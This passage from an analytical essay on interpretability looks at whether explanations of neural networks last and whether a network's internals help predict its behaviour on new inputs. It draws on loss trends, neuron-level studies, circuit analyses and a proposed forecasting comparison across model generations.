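This is a change in how quickly the loss falls over time, whereas a scaling law predicts the loss from a given amount of computation with a given training method. If computation grows by the same percentage every year, the law implies that the decline should slow down. For example, if the loss starts 0.30 above its floor and that gap shrinks by 10% a year, the loss falls by 0.030 in the first year and 0.027 in the second. The acceleration must therefore come from something else, such as faster growth in computation, better training methods or the way OpenAI measured the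 loss. OpenAI did not publish each model's computation alongside its loss, so outsiders cannot use the losses to check whether the law itself has changed.

The company attributes the fast rate mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to automation. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a more mundane version of this explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years' worth of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. If so, the fast rate is partly a one-time catch-up and may not continue.

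Progress during the slow period was also uneven. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 equals more than three years' progress at the slow rate of 0.022 a year. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, differed little from GPT-4. The post also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens, made when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this could have hidden some of the earlier progress, but it can't explain a break in 2026.

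Loss is also an unreliable guide to what models can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI notes that reasoning step by step makes models far more capable without lowering this loss. Someone who knew only the curve would have concluded that OpenAI made little progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Knowing how developers build the models would have helped them avoid this mistake, even without an explanation of the scaling law. But it would not have told them which abilities would appear at which loss, which OpenAI says was not at all clear in advance.

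### Neurons as units

Interpretability researchers have also had to reconsider which parts of a network their explanations should mention. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers came to believe that neurons typically respond to unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, hoping to recover the separate concepts as features.

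In October 2026, Cammarata challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. A month later, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

These results weaken a common objection to premise 1, that neurons are poor candidates for the parts of a mechanism. But they conflict with the older view less than the titles suggest. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron that signals legal language when positive and recipes when negative would count as having one concept for each sign, whereas the older method would count it as mixing two concepts. And a neuron that rarely contributes two concepts at once may still contribute different concepts in different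 texts.

A published model's weights are fixed, so when researchers revise their explanation of the same model, only the explanation changes. The effects of interventions also stay the same. Ablating a particular neuron changes the model's output by the same amount whether we describe the neuron as one unit, two units or a fragment of many features. But if neurons were cleaner in recent models than in older ones, the mechanism would have changed too. Researchers could check this by applying the new methods to the old models.

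### Whether a refuted account was ever understanding

A defender of explanations can reply that nobody understood batch normalization in 2015, although people thought they did. On this view, understanding why something happens requires an explanation that is at least roughly true, so a refuted explanation is not evidence that understanding fails to last.

The reply is reasonable as a point about the word "understanding", but it has to apply to findings as well as explanations. If refuted explanations don't count, neither do findings that failed to replicate. We are then comparing true explanations with true findings, and a true finding about a particular school in a particular year never becomes false either. Both can still fail when extended to new cases.

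Whether true accounts extend further than true findings is an empirical question. A correct account of how a transformer retrieves a stored value may not apply to Mamba, although both can do the task. The thesis becomes empty only if a defender refuses to call an account an explanation when it fails to extend, because then no discovery could count against it.

The restricted thesis is of little practical use, though, because it offers no way to recognize durable explanations in advance. A psychologist in 1970 could not have known that the relative-speed theory would fail, and an engineer in 2016 could not have known that the covariate-shift explanation would.

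An explanation may be more likely to last if it has survived an experiment that directly manipulates its proposed cause. The covariate shift explanation became popular before anyone had deliberately added shift, and the relative-speed theory held up until psychologists manipulated the speeds. Early support for the information bottleneck came from observing networks as they trained. These cases can't show that explanations that pass such tests last longer, because each is known for an explanation that was later challenged. A fair study would sample explanations from, say, 2015, record which had passed a direct test by then, and count how many of the explanations, and of the effects they explained, survive today.

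Agreement among rival explanations may be another sign that a claim will last. All the main theories of the Stroop effect tie it to reading, and that link has held up. Both new explanations of batch normalization make it unsurprising that other normalization methods also work. But rival explanations can share a mistake. Most theories of the Stroop effect placed the conflict late, when people choose a response, while Parris and colleagues concluded that task conflict arises earlier.

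## Predicting behavior on new inputs from a network's internals

An explanation that has passed every test so far may still not help predict what happens under new conditions. Researchers can measure whether an explanation of a neural network helps by comparing predictions made with and without knowledge of the network's internals.

### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after they changed the form of the questions. In one of their five tasks, the model names the country a city is in. A simple account is that the model first retrieves the country and then writes it down. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses that account to predict whether the model will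 answer correctly.

1. Find where the model holds the country. Let *h*<sub>1</sub> be its internal state on a question about Lima and *h*<sub>2</sub> its state on a question about Osaka. Replace *h*<sub>1</sub> with *h*<sub>1</sub> + *P*(*h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>1</sub>), where *P* keeps only the part of the difference that lies along certain directions. Adjust the directions until such swaps reliably make the model answer "Japan" to the question about Lima.
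2. Ask a question in an unfamiliar form, and copy the same part of the model's state into several familiar questions that it had answered correctly.
3. If the familiar questions now mostly get the new question's answer, that answer probably came through the usual mechanism, so predict that it is correct.

They compared this with two main alternatives. One was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. The other was a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt as input and is trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The probe also uses the model's internals, but without any account of how the model does the task.

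The other tasks were choosing the right name, judging whether a price falls within a range, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. Huang and colleagues changed each task in two ways that should not matter. The table shows one change per task and the best variant of each method. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

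| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the name, with Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Price range, with another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Country of a city, with unusual examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, with a distracting option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, with longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

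Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average score 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was much less consistent on questions in the familiar form, and the probe scored higher on prices (0.96 against 0.91). The city task shows how changing the prompt can widen the gap between methods. With examples from Vietnam in the prompt, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score to 0.74, while simulation stayed at 0.93.

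Part of the benefit came from knowing where to place the probe. An ordinary probe scored 0.81 instead of 0.61 on Chinese names when the researchers placed it where the model tracks which name is repeated. For the exam questions and the Harry Potter task, the position identified by the mechanistic account was the last token, where the probe would have gone anyway, so the account gave it no advantage.

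This is good evidence for the re-test version of the reply to Cronbach, because the account identifies what to check in each new case. It is not evidence for the predicted-variation version, because the method needs the model's internal state on the new question and so could not have predicted beforehand that a different currency sign would cause errors. A variable that strongly affects the answer may also be a poor predictor of whether the answer is correct. This was true of some states in early layers, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not it goes wrong later.

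### Attention patterns that foretell a rule

Huang and colleagues asked which of one network's answers would be right. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict which of several networks would generalize in a certain way. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, they trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every training example fitted two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "()))", but only the counting rule accepts "())(".

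All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On strings where the rules disagree, 24% of the networks followed the counting rule perfectly, and 10% followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Most of the rest fell in between, although 18 single-layer networks relied mostly on whether the first parenthesis was an opening one.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that separate misplaced parentheses from well-placed ones, using only familiar strings. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The researchers compared forecasts based on three kinds of information, testing them on networks they had not used for fitting. The scores mean the same as before, but here they are for ranking a network that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't.

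| Information | Networks held out at random | All networks with one training setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The training settings, which are effect-level information, forecast best under familiar conditions but hardly at all under new ones. The design of the comparison made that failure almost inevitable. Each held-out setting was a combination of depth and weight decay, and Li and colleagues scored each one separately. The 30 networks being ranked therefore had the same depth and weight decay, and differed only in their seeds and their number of heads, which had no significant effect. Nobody could have ranked them well from their settings. The result shows that internals can distinguish networks trained with the same depth and weight decay,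 which is useful, but it doesn't show that knowledge about training settings decays faster than knowledge about internals.

The last row of the table is also a problem for the reply to Cronbach. The statistics, such as how much attention a head gives to the end of the string and the size of its largest weight, don't involve nesting, yet they forecast slightly better than the head the researchers had interpreted. Looking inside the networks improved the forecasts, but it is unclear whether understanding what was there improved them further.

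### Signs that are not causes

The heads that tracked nesting were of two main kinds. One consistently attended to misplaced parentheses, and the other attended to either misplaced or well-placed ones, depending on how the string ended. Networks with either kind tended to follow the nesting rule. To test whether the heads were responsible, Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. This made networks with the first kind follow the rule less but networks with the second kind follow it more, so attention in the latter networks had hindered the rule-following it predicted.

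Something can be a good sign of an outcome even while working against it, as fire engines outside a building are a good sign of a fire. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be by-products of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The finding does not fully apply to the forecasts, though. The researchers had classified the heads that worked against the rule by their attention on the new strings, but a forecast can use only the familiar ones. A quarter of the second kind of head switched to attending to misplaced parentheses on the new strings. When the researchers classified heads by their attention on familiar strings, removing the attention patterns of either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule.

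Their second experiment, with 79 networks that turned statements into questions, separates prediction from causation more clearly. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network has to move "does" to the front, not the earlier "doesn't". Attention heads that attend to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted which networks would get this right, with a score of 0.76. But removing those heads' attention patterns changed the networks' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads predicted success without doing much to cause it, like the barometer that predicts a storm in Woodward's example.

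Li and colleagues conclude that prediction is a worthwhile goal whether or not the pattern is part of the mechanism. They are right for many purposes, but the distinction affects how long a forecast stays accurate. A pattern that is merely a by-product of the mechanism is reliable only as long as whatever links it to the behavior stays the same. A new training method could produce the same rule without the by-product, and the forecast would fail without warning.

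Their results also count against relying on ablations alone. Spreading a head's attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), so a researcher who tested a head only on familiar strings could easily dismiss one that matters a great deal on new ones.

### A forecast of failure that was only partly right

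The best-known circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification, which means choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right name is Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this and summarized the method as an algorithm that removes every name appearing more than once and outputs the one that remains. The circuit consists of 26 of the network's 144 attention heads. When the other heads' outputs were replaced with their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the network's preference for the right name.

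Taken literally, the algorithm should fail when both names appear twice, because no name is left after it removes the repeated ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeated Mary's name, and the share of prompts on which the network ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the share was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself increase errors. The algorithm had correctly predicted that repeating Mary's name would increase them, but it doesn't explain why the network still ranked the right name higher on more than three quarters of the prompts.

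In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated why. They measured the difference between the two names' logits, where a positive value means Mary's logit is higher.

| Prompt | Whole network | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 |

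The network reportedly picks Mary about 89% of the time when both names appear twice. This figure seems to be converted from the average logit gap (e<sup>2.12</sup> gives odds of about 8.3 to 1) rather than counted from prompts, which may be one reason it is higher than Wang and colleagues' figure.

The circuit did better than the full network on prompts where the circuit should have failed. This was an artifact of the test, which averages out every connection outside the circuit. The original prompts repeated only John's name, so the circuit had no connections from a second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. The new prompts repeated Mary's name too, but the test removed that information before it reached those heads, so they could suppress only John's name.

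In the intact network, the heads do receive that signal. Nainani and colleagues found that the network uses the same 26 heads for the new prompts, with 10 extra connections when Mary's name appears twice and 20 when it appears three times. The extra connections lead the network to suppress Mary as well, which explains the smaller gaps. It still favors her partly because some of the suppressing heads attend much more to the second "John" than to the second "Mary". The network also does better when Mary's name comes first, possibly because of an early head that favors whichever name comes first. Nainani and colleagues leave a full explanation of how the network chooses between the two names to later work.

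So the mechanism was more stable than the account of it. Rai and colleagues found circuits that failed on variants of their original task, but here every head carried over to the new inputs. The summary was wrong because it treats suppression as all or nothing, when the heads suppress names to varying degrees. With a more detailed account, researchers might have predicted a smaller gap instead of a failure, but they would have needed to know how strongly each head responds to each name.

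In a later study of the same network, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that its failure rate varied with the object one person gives the other, a factor the circuit account doesn't include. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts about "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 about a drink, a book or one of five other things. To pass, the network had to produce the right name as its next word, which is a stricter test than preferring one name to the other. "Gave the keys to" can also be followed by "the neighbor", so the network may often have continued with a word that was not a name. If so, the circuit's algorithm could still describe how the network chooses between names.

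Their search for an internal cause went less well. The sparse autoencoder feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". Removing it did not help, and accuracy on these prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The researchers repeated the analysis with five randomly generated sets of prompts, including the original one. The network failed on 75% to 93% of the prompts about keys in every set, but the same feature ranked first in only one, so the candidate explanation was less robust than the behavioral finding.

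### A competition on olympiad problems

Most of these tests involve small networks or simple tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition with a similar test for models that solve olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as different side lengths for a triangle. They must predict whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions. The plan was to use 30 unpublished test problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases.

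In trials on one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both methods' accuracy varied by 8 to 10 points between subsets of the data, so their ranking is uncertain. Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for December 1, 2026, and a workshop for December 11 or 12.

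The rules allow entrants to use weights, internal states, output probabilities and any other statistics of behavior. A purely behavioral method could therefore win, which makes the competition fairer than one restricted to interpretability methods. But the public examples cover every type of model in the hidden test, so a good result would show that a method works on new problems, not that it works on a new generation of models.

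### A fair comparison across model generations

Except for Li and colleagues' forecasts for held-out networks, these studies change the inputs and keep the network the same. Cronbach's problem also includes changes in the systems themselves, as when a prompting technique that helped one generation of models hurts the next. In a fair comparison, researchers would register both mechanistic and behavioral claims about one generation and score them on the next.

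1. Sample perhaps 40 effects in current models, whether or not anyone has explained them. One might be that an instruction to reason step by step improves planning.
2. Give three teams the same behavioral data and the same budget. One forecasts from behavior alone. One studies the internals and must state a mechanism for each effect. The third fits a statistical model to internal measurements without proposing any mechanism.
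3. Before the next generation exists, have every team state how likely each effect is to keep its direction under several named conditions, and how large it will be.
4. Once the new models are available, let the second and third teams inspect them and revise their forecasts. They may run the models on other inputs, but not on the ones used for scoring.
5. Measure the effects and score all the forecasts, along with the simple forecast that nothing will change.

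The forecasts from step 3 test the predicted-variation version, and the revisions in step 4 test the re-test version. The inspection also shows how often the old mechanisms remain, which provides evidence about the fixed-mechanism version. The third team is necessary because the general attention statistics did as well as the interpreted heads in the parentheses experiment. Without the third team, a win for the second team might show only that internal data are useful.

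One suitable measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the effect kept its direction and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose six of ten effects persist. A team that gave all ten effects a probability of 0.7 scores (6 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.49)/10 = 0.25. Another team gave 0.9 to six effects, of which five persisted, and 0.2 to four, of which one persisted. It scores (5 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.64 + 3 × 0.04)/10 = 0.162. The second team does better despite two misses because it could tell which effects were fragile. All teams must answer the same questions, or a team could do well by making only safe claims.

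The choice of conditions matters as much as the scoring. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model with a neuron that affects whether it uses a masculine word. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, nobody can tell whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. The two readings lead to different predictions only for cases such as a female doctor, so the test should include such cases. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They rate attention patterns as failing all three, which seems too harsh on prediction given Li and colleagues' results.

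A single change in training could alter many of the forty effects in a new model at once, so they would not be forty independent trials. The comparison therefore needs several model families, and their developers would have to give the teams access to the weights. The organizers should also score the original forecasts again on the second and third successors to see which kind of claim loses accuracy faster.
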